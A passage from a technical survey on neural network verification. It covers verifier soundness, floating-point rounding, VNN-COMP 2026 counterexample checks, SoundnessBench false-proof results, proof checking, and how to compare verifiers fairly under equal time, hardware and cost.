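The paper also derives a reference that, like LP-ALL, is the best result a family of methods can reach. Its method writes a network as one increasing function minus another and bounds each by its values at two opposite corners of the input box. The resulting enclosure can never be smaller than the function's total variation, which for a single input is the sum of all its rises and falls. For 1 − |x − 1| with x between 0 and 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the true size is 1 and the total variation is 2. One way of splitting this function gives an enclosure of size 4, and another gives 2. The looser enclosure exceeds the true size by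 3. A better split can remove 2 of that excess, but removing the last 1 takes a different method.

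## Checking that a tighter bound is also a correct one

All the measures so far assume that the verifier is sound, so that L never exceeds m*. If a fault pushes L too high, they all improve: the gap U − L shrinks, output ranges get narrower, and certified accuracy and certified radii rise. A real gain in tightness has the same effects, so you can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

A program that runs an attack and returns the attack value U as its "lower bound" would have zero gap to the attack on every input, and it would certify every input that the attack fails to break. On the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues trained for a radius of 0.4, a perfect verifier would have a certified accuracy of 51.0%. This useless program would score 60.8% using their PGD results.

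At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou proved every case in a set built on vision transformers, and no other entrant found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report for the transformer cases, the verifier ACT proved all 200 and the next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Again, nobody found a counterexample. ACT may have had tighter bounds, but a bug could have produced the same scores.

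### Where wrong bounds come from

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of this rounding with the SoftSign activation, x / (1 + |x|). Mathematically, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but the 32-bit version returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A property proved for the mathematical function can therefore fail in the code. The verifier's own arithmetic is also rounded, so a lower bound that is rounded up may exceed m*.

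Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers tolerate small violations of their constraints and optimality conditions, often around a millionth, so the minimum they report can be slightly too high or too low.

The network that runs may also differ from the one the verifier analysed. Verifiers usually read networks from ONNX files. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that ONNX doesn't fix the order of the arithmetic, which matters in floating point. In 32-bit arithmetic, if you start with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Parallel execution can change the order from run to run, and some runtimes merge layers or switch algorithms to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who searched for floating-point counterexamples to properties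 that verifiers had proved for the idealised network, and Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

Numerical errors are usually tiny, so they tend to change a verdict only when m* is close to zero. In the network with margin 1 − |x|, m* is 1 − ε. Suppose a verifier treats any bound above −0.0001 as positive, and a separate program accepts any margin below 0.0001 as a counterexample:

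| Radius ε | m* | Correct verdict | Verifier with tolerance | Counterexample check with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | robust | robust | not robust |
| 1.00001 | −0.00001 | not robust | robust | not robust |

A tolerance on the inputs can have a larger effect, because the network may amplify it. If each of 784 pixels lowers the margin by 1 per unit of change, letting every pixel go 0.0001 outside its range lowers the smallest margin by 0.078.

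Programming errors are a separate problem, and they can shift a bound by any amount.

### Verifying the code that runs

In principle, the way to deal with rounding is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers reason about the exact floating-point operations in code, and Manino and colleagues tested eight of them. These are general tools for C programs, so their error rates don't carry over to neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 450 safe and 462 unsafe C programs, ranging from a single activation function to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct verdicts come from several methods, such as testing every possible 32-bit input or building the program so that its verdict is known in advance. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

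| Software verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, 11% of the tools' results were correct, 3% were incorrect and 86% were inconclusive. When the tools did reach a verdict, it was wrong 22% of the time.

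Nearly all of the 225 wrong verdicts were false alarms, which would make a tool look looser than it is. The only false proofs were ten from PeSCo. Of the wrong verdicts, 139 came on programs that test a single mathematical or activation function. Most of these programs call C's standard maths library, whose exact rounding depends on the system. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for the library's functions, using two different libraries, CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts almost disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo had returned almost no verdicts on programs that call the standard library. They returned more with the explicit code, but most of these were wrong with one of the two libraries.

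The tools could rarely solve cases involving whole networks. The average tool solved 3% of the cases using VNN-COMP's reinforcement learning controllers and none of those using its probability density networks. Verifying the code directly therefore can't yet replace verifying the idealised network.

The study also describes a bug that made ESBMC appear to improve. Manino and colleagues, who help to develop the tool, ran its yearly versions on the same benchmark. The number of "safe" verdicts jumped around 2022 and 2023, but many of the new ones were wrong because one algorithm had been implemented incorrectly. Nobody noticed the bug until an earlier version of NeuroCodeBench came out, after which the number of incorrect verdicts fell from 295 to zero.

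It is less clear how often rounding changes a verdict on ordinary test cases. When Manino and colleagues translated VNN-COMP networks into C, the known counterexamples still worked for all but two of 208 properties. That suggests the problem is rare, at least for these small networks. The researchers had no similar way to check the properties that verifiers had proved.

### How VNN-COMP 2026 checks counterexamples

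VNN-COMP calls a case "sat" if a counterexample exists and "unsat" if none does, meaning the property holds. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because loosening the constraints can turn an unsat case into a sat one. In the example above, at a radius of 0.99999, one verifier could correctly prove robustness while another returned x = 1.00005, which lies just outside the box and has a negative margin. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both answers could count as correct.

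The 2026 procedure removes the tolerance on the input:

1. The organisers check that the submitted input meets the original input constraints exactly.
2. They run the network on it in a fixed environment (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU) and ignore any outputs that the verifier reported.
3. If the resulting outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It also shows that any verifier that answered unsat was wrong.
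4. If the outputs miss by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". The verifier gets full points, but the result can't count against a verifier that answered unsat.
5. Any other counterexample is incorrect.

The separate class exists because a genuine counterexample near the boundary may give slightly different outputs in the verifier and the reference runtime. This is a reasonable compromise, but two contradictory answers can both earn full points when the outputs fall within the 0.0001 band. The reference outputs are also rounded, so another version of the runtime could classify a borderline case differently. The processor also varies between teams, because the check runs on the type of machine each team chose.

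A bigger limitation is that the procedure tests only sat answers. An unsat answer stands unless some other verifier finds a valid counterexample. False proofs are therefore most likely to go undetected on cases where counterexamples are hard to find. These are also cases where we would expect a tighter verifier to outperform others.

### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests unsat answers directly. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to contain counterexamples that attacks rarely find. For each network, they drew ten random inputs and placed a counterexample near the edge of the box around each one. They trained the network to misclassify these points by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the boxes. The two aims conflict, and training on new attack points tended to undo earlier progress, so they reused the points from the last 300 rounds.

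They then attacked each box using PGD, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, a set of other attacks. They dropped every case where an attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. Each network also comes with ten ordinary inputs, so that developers can't assume every case has a counterexample.

Any verifier that claims a proof on one of the 206 cases is wrong. Converted from percentages to counts, the false proofs were:

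| Verifier | Average pooling (20 cases) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) | All others (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
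| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. It treated every pooling window as moving by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by any other amount. The developers have since fixed this. Both verifiers could produce the same false proof because of this error, so agreement between verifiers that share code is weak evidence that a result is correct. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi.

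No verifier gave a false proof on the networks built only from fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. VNN-COMP's own SoundnessBench cases mainly use these operators, so they would have missed both problems. Passing a soundness test is evidence only about the kinds of layer included in that test.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every SoundnessBench case in the 2025 competition was sat. A verifier could therefore avoid errors by never answering unsat. Of the 60 cases in the 2026 set, 45 are sat, 14 are unsat and one is undecided. NeuralSAT received penalties on eight sat cases, but these may not all be for false proofs, because a sat answer without a valid counterexample is also penalised. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on the undecided case. No verifier produced a valid counterexample for that case, so α,β-CROWN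 probably submitted an invalid one.

α,β-CROWN also found valid counterexamples for all 45 sat cases. This is a good result, but it weakens the test, because a verifier that finds the counterexample early may never reach the bounding code that the case was meant to check.

### Formulas with known answers

The SAT ReLU cases get their answers from logic. Each one encodes a formula made of true-or-false variables, and a counterexample exists exactly when some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a)", with a and b between 0 and 1. The network computes

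y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a),

y2 = (a − ReLU(2a − 1)) + (b − ReLU(2b − 1)).

Each ReLU in y1 equals 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true, so y1 reaches 1 only when both clauses hold. y2 is zero only if a and b are each exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must satisfy both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, and a = 0, b = 1 does. Adding the clause "(a or not b)" subtracts ReLU(b − a) from y1. No values of a and b then satisfy both conditions, so the case becomes unsat.

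Manino and colleagues build their own version of these cases from satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. To make a satisfiable formula, they choose the answer first and add only clauses that it satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable one, they start from "a and not a" and repeatedly replace a clause C with the equivalent pair "C or x" and "C or not x". All ten of PeSCo's false proofs were on networks of this kind.

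Rounding hardly matters here. When the chosen values satisfy the formula, every number in the network is a small whole number, which floating point stores exactly. An unsatisfiable formula would look satisfiable only if the tolerance on the two outputs reached 0.5. A wrong answer is therefore much more likely to come from a bug than from a borderline case. VNN-COMP 2026 used 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, and α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck answered all 100 correctly.

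Both of these benchmarks check only verdicts, so they miss errors that don't change the sign of the bound. Detecting those errors requires a case where m* is known. For example, on the network with margin 1 − |x|, no sound verifier can return a bound greater than 1 − ε.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also supply evidence for each answer. For sat, the counterexample is enough. For unsat, Marabou can record a proof while it searches, a feature that *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the proof format as a tree with the same case splits as the search. At each leaf, the linear constraints contradict one another, and the proof stores the multipliers that combine them into a single impossible equation.

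For example, suppose the combined equation is a + b − c = 0, where a and b lie between 0 and 1 and c lies between 3 and 4. The left side is at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so it cannot equal zero. A checker does this kind of sum at every leaf, without searching. If rounding caused the verifier to report a contradiction that doesn't exist, the check fails at that leaf and the user gets a warning.

The main drawback is the size of the proof. The tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing facts that the proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verification time. In a comparison with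 a time limit, a verifier could complete fewer proofs because of that overhead.

The checker must also be correct. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so some of the same doubts apply to it as to the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reimplements it in a language that allows proofs about the checker. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the new version is slower because it uses exact arithmetic. Another approach is to prove the verifier's code correct once, instead of checking every result. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk.

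A checked proof is the strongest evidence available for an individual unsat result, although it usually applies to the network's mathematical definition and not to the code that runs, which rounds its arithmetic. Checked proofs can't yet be used to compare many verifiers, because VNN-COMP doesn't require unsat proofs. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal.

### What to report beside a tightness figure

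Until such proofs are standard, a tightness figure needs another soundness check alongside it. The one that takes the least computation is to count the cases where L is greater than U. Since L ≤ m* ≤ U, any excess beyond rounding error means that either the bound or the attack's evaluation is wrong. ACT does a similar check inside the network by running sample inputs and testing whether the computed values fall within the verifier's bounds. This can expose a bug even when no counterexample exists.

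Test cases with known answers should contain the same kinds of layers as the networks being compared, given how the average-pooling bug escaped notice. Reporting how many proofs rely on a bound very close to zero also helps. If one verifier leads another by three images and five of its proofs have bounds below 0.0001, rounding could explain the lead.

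## Comparing verifiers under equal time, hardware and cost

Most verifiers can prove a tighter bound if they run for longer, so a comparison of tightness means little unless they get equal time. Extra time often helps little. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* compares one round of bound tightening with ten, inside the verifier Marabou. Ten rounds solved 301 queries instead of 298 but took 37% longer. A fair test would also give the one-round version 37% more time, because it might then solve the same three queries. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), the tightest setting solves a linear program for every unstable ReLU. Using intervals instead for half of these ReLUs halved the runtime and, on a benchmark of protein graphs, left the number of proofs unchanged at radii up to 0.01.

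### What to hold equal

At least six quantities can serve as the budget, and they favour different kinds of verifier:

| Budget | Question | Verifiers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long does a user wait for one answer? | Those that spread a query over many cores or a graphics processor |
| Processor time, added up over all cores | How much computation does an answer take? | Those that do little work in total, even if they run on one core |
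| Money | How many answers does a fixed sum buy? | Those that keep rented hardware busy or run well on cheap machines |
| Memory | Which problems fit on a given machine? | Those that store few bounds and few open subproblems |
| Optimiser iterations | How much does the bound improve per step? | Those with few but slow steps |
| Branch-and-bound subproblems | How much do tighter bounds shrink the search? | Those that spend a long time on each subproblem |

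*Fit-LRP* (2026) reports three of these for the same runs. It verifies neural network controllers for a robot arm and for an epidemic by dividing the possible states into about 3,000 regions each and proving a stability condition on every region. The baseline is α,β-CROWN with clipping, a quick approximate way to tighten bounds using constraints that the verifier already knows. The new version computes the final bound with an exact linear program instead:

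| Measure | Robot arm | Change | Epidemic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subproblems | 303,942 → 167,795 | −45% | 474,538 → 366,869 | −23% |
| Seconds on one processor | 9,701 → 8,806 | −9% | 6,078 → 5,791 | −5% |
| Seconds with unlimited processors | 103 → 12 | −88% | 71 → 63 | −11% |

With unlimited processors, all the regions could run at once, so the last row shows the time for the slowest region. On the robot arm, the gain in that row comes mostly from one very hard region, whose time fell from 103 seconds to 10.4. Processor time falls much less than the number of subproblems because each subproblem takes longer with the exact linear program, about 52 milliseconds instead of 32.

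A verifier can take longer despite needing fewer subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify*, which introduced the clipping method, tests a relaxed version and a more thorough one. On a set of networks used in computer systems, both proved 194 cases. The thorough version needed 7% fewer subproblems than the best relaxed version but took 2.4 times as long. On a set of photograph classifiers, tightening every neuron instead of 20 per layer cut the average number of subproblems from 342 to 278 but raised the average time from 15.1 to 22.7 seconds.

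*E-Globe* (2026) plots the lower bound against rounds of branching. Its rule for choosing splits raises the bound faster per round than the standard rule, but the bound may rise no faster per second if each round takes longer.

Iterations are no easier to compare. *Clip-and-Verify* measures bound error against time for several ways of solving the same small linear programs, averaged over 30 million calls on one hard case:

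| Method | Iteration limit | Time per call | Mean bound error | Calls without a valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, dual simplex | 1 | 2.08 s | 0.401 | 0% |
| Gurobi, dual simplex | 10 | 2.47 s | 0.0007 | 0% |
| Gurobi, no limit | – | 2.50 s | 0 | 0% |
| PDLP | 1 | 2.23 s | under 0.0000001 | 81% |
| PDLP | 20 | 6.02 s | under 0.0000001 | 38% |
| Clipping | – | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 | 0% |

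Gurobi spends most of its time preparing the problem, so stopping after one iteration saves only 17% of the time and makes the bound much worse. PDLP, Google's solver for single very large linear programs, often has no valid bound when it stops early, and its tiny mean error covers only the calls that succeeded. Clipping is clearly the best of the three for this job. Each timed call presumably covers a large batch of programs, because 30 million calls at 0.0028 seconds each would take 23 hours, and the whole verifier finishes this case in 6.9 seconds.

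### How a cutoff decides the ranking

Suppose verifier A proves 60 of 100 cases within 1 second and 62 within 300 seconds, while verifier B proves 40 within 1 second and 75 within 300 seconds. A leads by 20 cases at the shorter limit, but B leads by 13 at the longer one. Someone who checks a network repeatedly during training would want A, while someone who certifies a finished controller once would want B.

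A user with five minutes per case could also run A for the first second and B for the rest. That would prove about 75 cases if B can also prove every case that A proves in its first second, and up to 100 if the cases they prove overlap as little as possible. König and colleagues see major potential in such combinations, because the verifiers they tested do well on different problems.

Researchers often have to choose new time limits when they move to different hardware. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) both reran VNN-COMP cases on a machine with 64 cores and a recent graphics card. They replaced the competition's limits, which varied from case to case, with uniform limits of 900 seconds (1,800 for one benchmark in the earlier paper), chosen by experiment so that the verifiers scored about as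 well as they had in the 2022 competition. Matching the earlier scores is a sensible check that every tool is working properly, but using results to choose the limit means the new comparison may partly reproduce the old ranking. Timing a few fixed calculations on both machines and scaling the original limits by the ratio would avoid this.

Results for cases that finish close to the time limit can also change from run to run. *FocusBranch*, which used measured runtimes to plan its search, warns that repeating the experiments may occasionally change the outcome of such cases. If two verifiers differ by three proofs and five proofs finished in the last few seconds, those five are worth rerunning.

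### Curves instead of a single cutoff

For one case, the simplest alternative is to plot each verifier's lower bound L against time. The plot shows when L crosses zero and, if a verifier failed, whether its bound was still improving when it stopped. A bound that has stayed at −0.05 for four minutes and one that has risen steadily from −2 to −0.05 are equal at the time limit, but only the second is likely to improve with more time.

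A cactus plot compares verifiers across a whole set of cases. It sorts each verifier's solved cases from fastest to slowest and plots the number solved on the horizontal axis against the time limit on the vertical axis. A curve is better if it is lower and extends further to the right. In the example above, A's curve is lower up to 60 cases, then climbs steeply and stops at 62. B's curve crosses it and continues to 75. Each time limit is a horizontal line across the plot, so readers can choose their own. But the plot doesn't show which cases each verifier solved, so it can't show how well two verifiers would work together.

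Researchers who study optimisation solvers often reduce a curve to one number by measuring the area under it. *Measuring the impact of primal heuristics* introduced the idea for the quality of the best solution found so far. With a gap g(t) that starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the solver finishes, the score up to a time limit T is

area = ∫ g(t) dt, from 0 to T,

and a smaller area is better. *GRIMIP* (2026), which tunes mixed-integer solvers, uses a version based on the gap between the solver's two bounds. It measures that gap relative to the bounds themselves and caps it at 1, a cap that normally applies whenever one bound is negative and the other positive.

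That version would work badly for verification. While a case is undecided, L is negative and the attack value U is positive, so the capped gap would stay at 1 until the verdict. A verifier that raised L from −100 to −0.01 would get no credit for it. A better choice is to divide by a fixed quantity that all the verifiers share, such as

g(t) = (U − L(t)) / (U − L_IBP),

where L_IBP is the interval bound. Even this gap rewards progress that proves nothing, so it suits comparisons of tightness better than comparisons of proofs.

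The area still depends on the time limit. *The confined primal integral* (Berthold and Csizmadia, 2020) compares two solvers that both reach a gap of 10% after 1 second. The first reaches 1% after 10 seconds and soon stops. The second takes two minutes to reach 1%, reaches 0.8% after half an hour and then makes no more progress. Most users would probably prefer the first. If its final gap of 1% counts until the time limit, its area is about 38 after one hour, against 44 for the second solver. The second solver's area becomes smaller than the first's after about 1 hour and 52 minutes, and after two hours the areas are about 74 for the first and 73 for the second. Comparing an incomplete verifier that stops early with a complete one that keeps searching would pose the same problem.

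Berthold and Csizmadia therefore multiply the gap by a weight that shrinks exponentially with time. If a second at the two-hour limit counts a tenth as much as a second at the start, the areas become 29.9 and 36.7. With that rate of decay, the second solver can't get the smaller area, however long the limit is. The rate is still a choice, and discounting late progress isn't always right. *Promoting Generalization for Exact Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation* (2023) recommends the area for users who want good solutions as soon as possible and the final gap for users who care only about quality over a longer period. The final gap therefore suits a safety proof that someone needs only once.

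### Timeouts and average runtimes

The share of inputs that are really robust lies between the share proved and the share with no known counterexample, and each timeout widens this range by leaving a case undecided. Suppose the 100 cases above include 15 with known counterexamples. After 300 seconds, the robust share is between 62% and 85% according to A's results, and between 75% and 85% according to B's. Comparing the lower ends is fair for two verifiers but not for two networks, because a network with more timeouts may be just as robust. If 5% of runs time out, as 4.99% did in the tests behind one VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, the range is too wide to rank two networks whose certified accuracies differ by three points.

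Average runtimes are even more sensitive to timeouts. Suppose A proves 60 cases in 1 second each and two in 200 seconds each, and B proves 40 in 1 second each and 35 in 100 seconds each. With a limit of 300 seconds, and counting every other case as a timeout, the averages are:

| Treatment of timeouts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 7 s | 47 s |
| Counted as 300 s | 119 s | 110 s |
| Counted as 3,000 s | 1,145 s | 785 s |

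Excluding timeouts makes A look more than six times faster than B, mainly because A fails on the cases that take B a long time. Counting each timeout as 300 seconds nearly produces a tie, but it understates both verifiers' runtimes, since a run stopped at the limit might have needed days. Counting each timeout as ten times the limit puts B clearly ahead, but almost all of A's average then comes from the penalty, so the average mostly reflects the number of timeouts.

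In one of its main comparisons, *Clip-and-Verify* averages each verifier's time over only the cases that verifier proved. On one benchmark of 30 cases, β-CROWN proved 20 at an average of 29 seconds, and the strongest version of the new method proved 27 at an average of 46 seconds. If the seven extra proofs took about 95 seconds each, the new method could be as fast as β-CROWN on the shared cases. Averaging over the cases that both verifiers solve, and reporting the number of additional proofs separately, would show whether it is.

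A single timeout can also account for most of a reported speedup. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the same paper reports total times of 280.5 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 150.3 seconds for a version with clipping. In the paper's breakdown, both averaged 1.03 seconds on 137 of the 139 cases that clipping proved. On one of the other two, α,β-CROWN took 19 seconds and clipping took 2.6. On the last, α,β-CROWN reached its 120-second limit and clipping took 7.7 seconds. The paper describes the totals as covering only proved cases, but α,β-CROWN's total is consistent with the breakdown only if it includes the timeout as 120 seconds. Without that case, the totals would be about 160 and 143 seconds. Clipping does help on hard cases, but the ratio of nearly two is a poor guide to its speed on a typical one.

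### Processors and graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) can compute bounds for thousands of subproblems at once, so a verifier that uses one usually devotes the whole device to a single query. A verifier that runs on one processor core leaves the other cores free for other queries. Suppose a GPU verifier takes 10 seconds per query, and a single-core verifier takes 160 seconds on a 64-core machine that rents for the same price. For one query, the GPU verifier is 16 times faster. With enough queries to keep both machines busy for an hour, the GPU verifier completes 360 and the 64-core machine completes 1,440.

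Testing one verifier on both CPUs and GPUs separates the effect of the hardware from that of the method. *Fast and Complete* (2020) ran an early version of α,β-CROWN's approach on one, two, four and eight CPU cores, then on one core with a GPU. The GPU setup was much faster than eight cores, particularly on the wider and deeper networks, which suggests that a GPU helps most when there is enough work to use its full capacity.

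Comparisons across devices often change other parts of the setup too. On the epidemic controller, *Fit-LRP* reports 25,665 seconds for α,β-CROWN with clipping on a GPU and 81 seconds for its own search on 64 cores, a factor of 317. But the GPU run treated all the states as one problem and needed 127 million subproblems, while the run on 64 cores verified 2,710 regions separately. Clipping on those regions, without the new exact bounds, took 6,078 seconds on one core, about four times faster than the GPU run. As the paper acknowledges, much of the advantage comes from dividing the problem. Running the GPU verifier on the separate regions would show how much of the advantage remains when both methods divide the problem the same way.

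König and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing GPU verifiers only with each other and CPU verifiers only with each other. This is fair within each group, but a user deciding which machine to buy needs a comparison between the two groups.

Some papers compare their runtimes with published ones from other machines. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that its own hardware was weaker, with a ten-year-old four-core processor and no GPU. This argument is sound if the new method is faster, since better hardware should only increase its lead, but a slower result would have been inconclusive.

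### The VNN-COMP rules

VNN-COMP holds money equal. In 2026, teams chose one of three Amazon cloud machines for each tool they entered, and the organisers treat the three as equal in cost:

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | GPU | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

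Ladner and colleagues explain that whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each case, and the limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours. A benchmark could include six cases with an hour each or 100 cases with 3.6 minutes each. Every correct answer within the limit earns the same points, with no bonus for speed, although *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* notes that earlier editions had one.

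The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, using the fastest of its runs on trivial networks. In 2026 the startup time ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. The organisers use it only to adjust the time limits. The adjustment matters for a benchmark such as safeNLP, a set of text classifiers with a limit of 20 seconds per case. Without it, ACT would have about 9 seconds for verification and nnenum about 19.

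Equal cost is a reasonable way to compare machines that have no other common unit, and letting teams choose their machines means nobody has to run on unsuitable hardware. But comparing by cost ties the result to one company's rental prices, and a laboratory that already owns a GPU or a 64-core server faces different costs.

Results on hardware the teams chose themselves don't establish which hardware is better. In 2026, the three tools on the 64-processor machine finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth in the regular track. But PyRAT came third on that machine in 2025 and third again in 2026 after moving to a GPU, though the tools, cases and opponents also changed between the two years.

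A larger weakness is that the competition gives each tool one case at a time. In the example with 360 and 1,440 queries per hour, the single-core verifier would score no points under a limit of 100 seconds per case, even though it answers four times as many queries for the same money. Its developers would have to spread each query over many cores to score. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode, which could let tools work on many cases at once, among their ideas for future competitions.

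The six-hour cap also makes the time limit for each case depend on the number of cases. ACAS Xu has 186 cases, so each gets 116 seconds, although the original verification times ranged from seconds to days. Halving the number of cases would allow nearly four minutes each and might favour a different tool. Most of the six hours may also go unused, because the cap applies to the sum of the limits and time saved on an easy case isn't added to a hard one. The report's cactus plots show how each tool would have done with shorter limits, but not with longer ones.

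The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which tests tools on ordinary programs, holds processor time equal instead. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* describes a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per run, added up over four processing units, with 15 GB of memory on identical machines. A tool that keeps all four units busy must therefore finish in under four minutes. This rewards efficient computation rather than the use of more cores. The limit works because the machines offer no GPU, so the organisers don't have to decide how many processor seconds to count for each GPU second.

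### When tighter bounds give a worse result

Verifiers often spend part of their budget on tightening the intermediate bounds before the main search begins. A MILP encoding needs a lower and an upper bound on the input of every ReLU, and tighter ones should make the problem easier to solve. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, tested whether they do. They computed three kinds of bounds for digit classifiers:

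- Naive bounds come from a simple formula that gives one value for a whole layer.
- Weak bounds come from solving linear programs for each neuron.
- Strong bounds come from solving mixed-integer programs for each neuron, with up to an hour for each bound.

Across 96 networks, the weak bounds on the last layer were usually close to the strong ones and took much less time to compute. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the weak bound was twice the strong one. The difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

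The solver Gurobi then used each kind of bound to search for a small change that would alter the classification of a digit. The tests covered one network from each of four architectures and ten images per network, with a time limit of one hour. Gurobi solved the most problems to optimality with strong bounds, followed by weak and then naive bounds. Among problems that came within 1% of optimality, however, weak bounds did better overall and beat strong bounds in some ranges of the gap. On the network with two layers of 800 neurons, more problems came within 1% of optimality with weak bounds than with strong ones. Strong bounds did best on the deepest networks, and even naive bounds worked well on the shallower ones.

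Badilla and colleagues did not count the time spent on tightening against the solver's one-hour limit, so it can't explain why the strong bounds did worse. A more likely explanation is that changing the bounds changes the order in which the solver explores the cases, and a slightly tighter encoding can happen to produce a slower search. With only ten images per network, a small difference could also be chance. The results are good evidence that tighter intermediate bounds don't guarantee a better final result, but weaker evidence for the paper's rule of thumb that weak bounds are the best general choice.

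Charging for the tightening time would favour the weak bounds further, by an amount that depends on how many queries share the same bounds. If tightening takes P minutes and each query then takes q minutes, N queries take

P + Nq

minutes in total. Suppose strong bounds take 600 minutes to compute and reduce each query to 5 minutes, while weak bounds take 10 minutes and leave each query at 8. The weak bounds are faster for up to 196 queries, and the strong bounds are faster from 197 onwards.

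## How settings and intermediate bounds change the comparison

Even with the same time and hardware, a verifier can return different bounds for the same case depending on its settings. These include how long it spends improving its bounding lines, which neurons it splits first, and how many subproblems the graphics card handles at once. A difference between two verifiers' bounds may therefore come from their settings rather than their methods.

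### The lower slope of one ReLU

If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 2, the lower line αz, with slope α between 0 and 1, is α below the ReLU at z = −1 and 2(1 − α) below it at z = 2. A smaller slope therefore makes the lower bound tighter for negative inputs but looser for positive ones.

The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Consider the margins

m₁(z) = 0.3 + ReLU(z) − z/2,

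m₂(z) = 0.3 + ReLU(z) − z/10.

Both have a true minimum of 0.3, at z = 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with αz leaves a linear function, which is lowest at one end of the range:

| Lower slope α | L for m₁ | L for m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

CROWN's default rule sets the slope to 1 for this range, and the resulting bounds prove neither margin positive. A slope of 0 proves only the second margin positive. The best slopes are 0.5 for the first margin and 0.1 for the second, and each gives the exact minimum of its margin.

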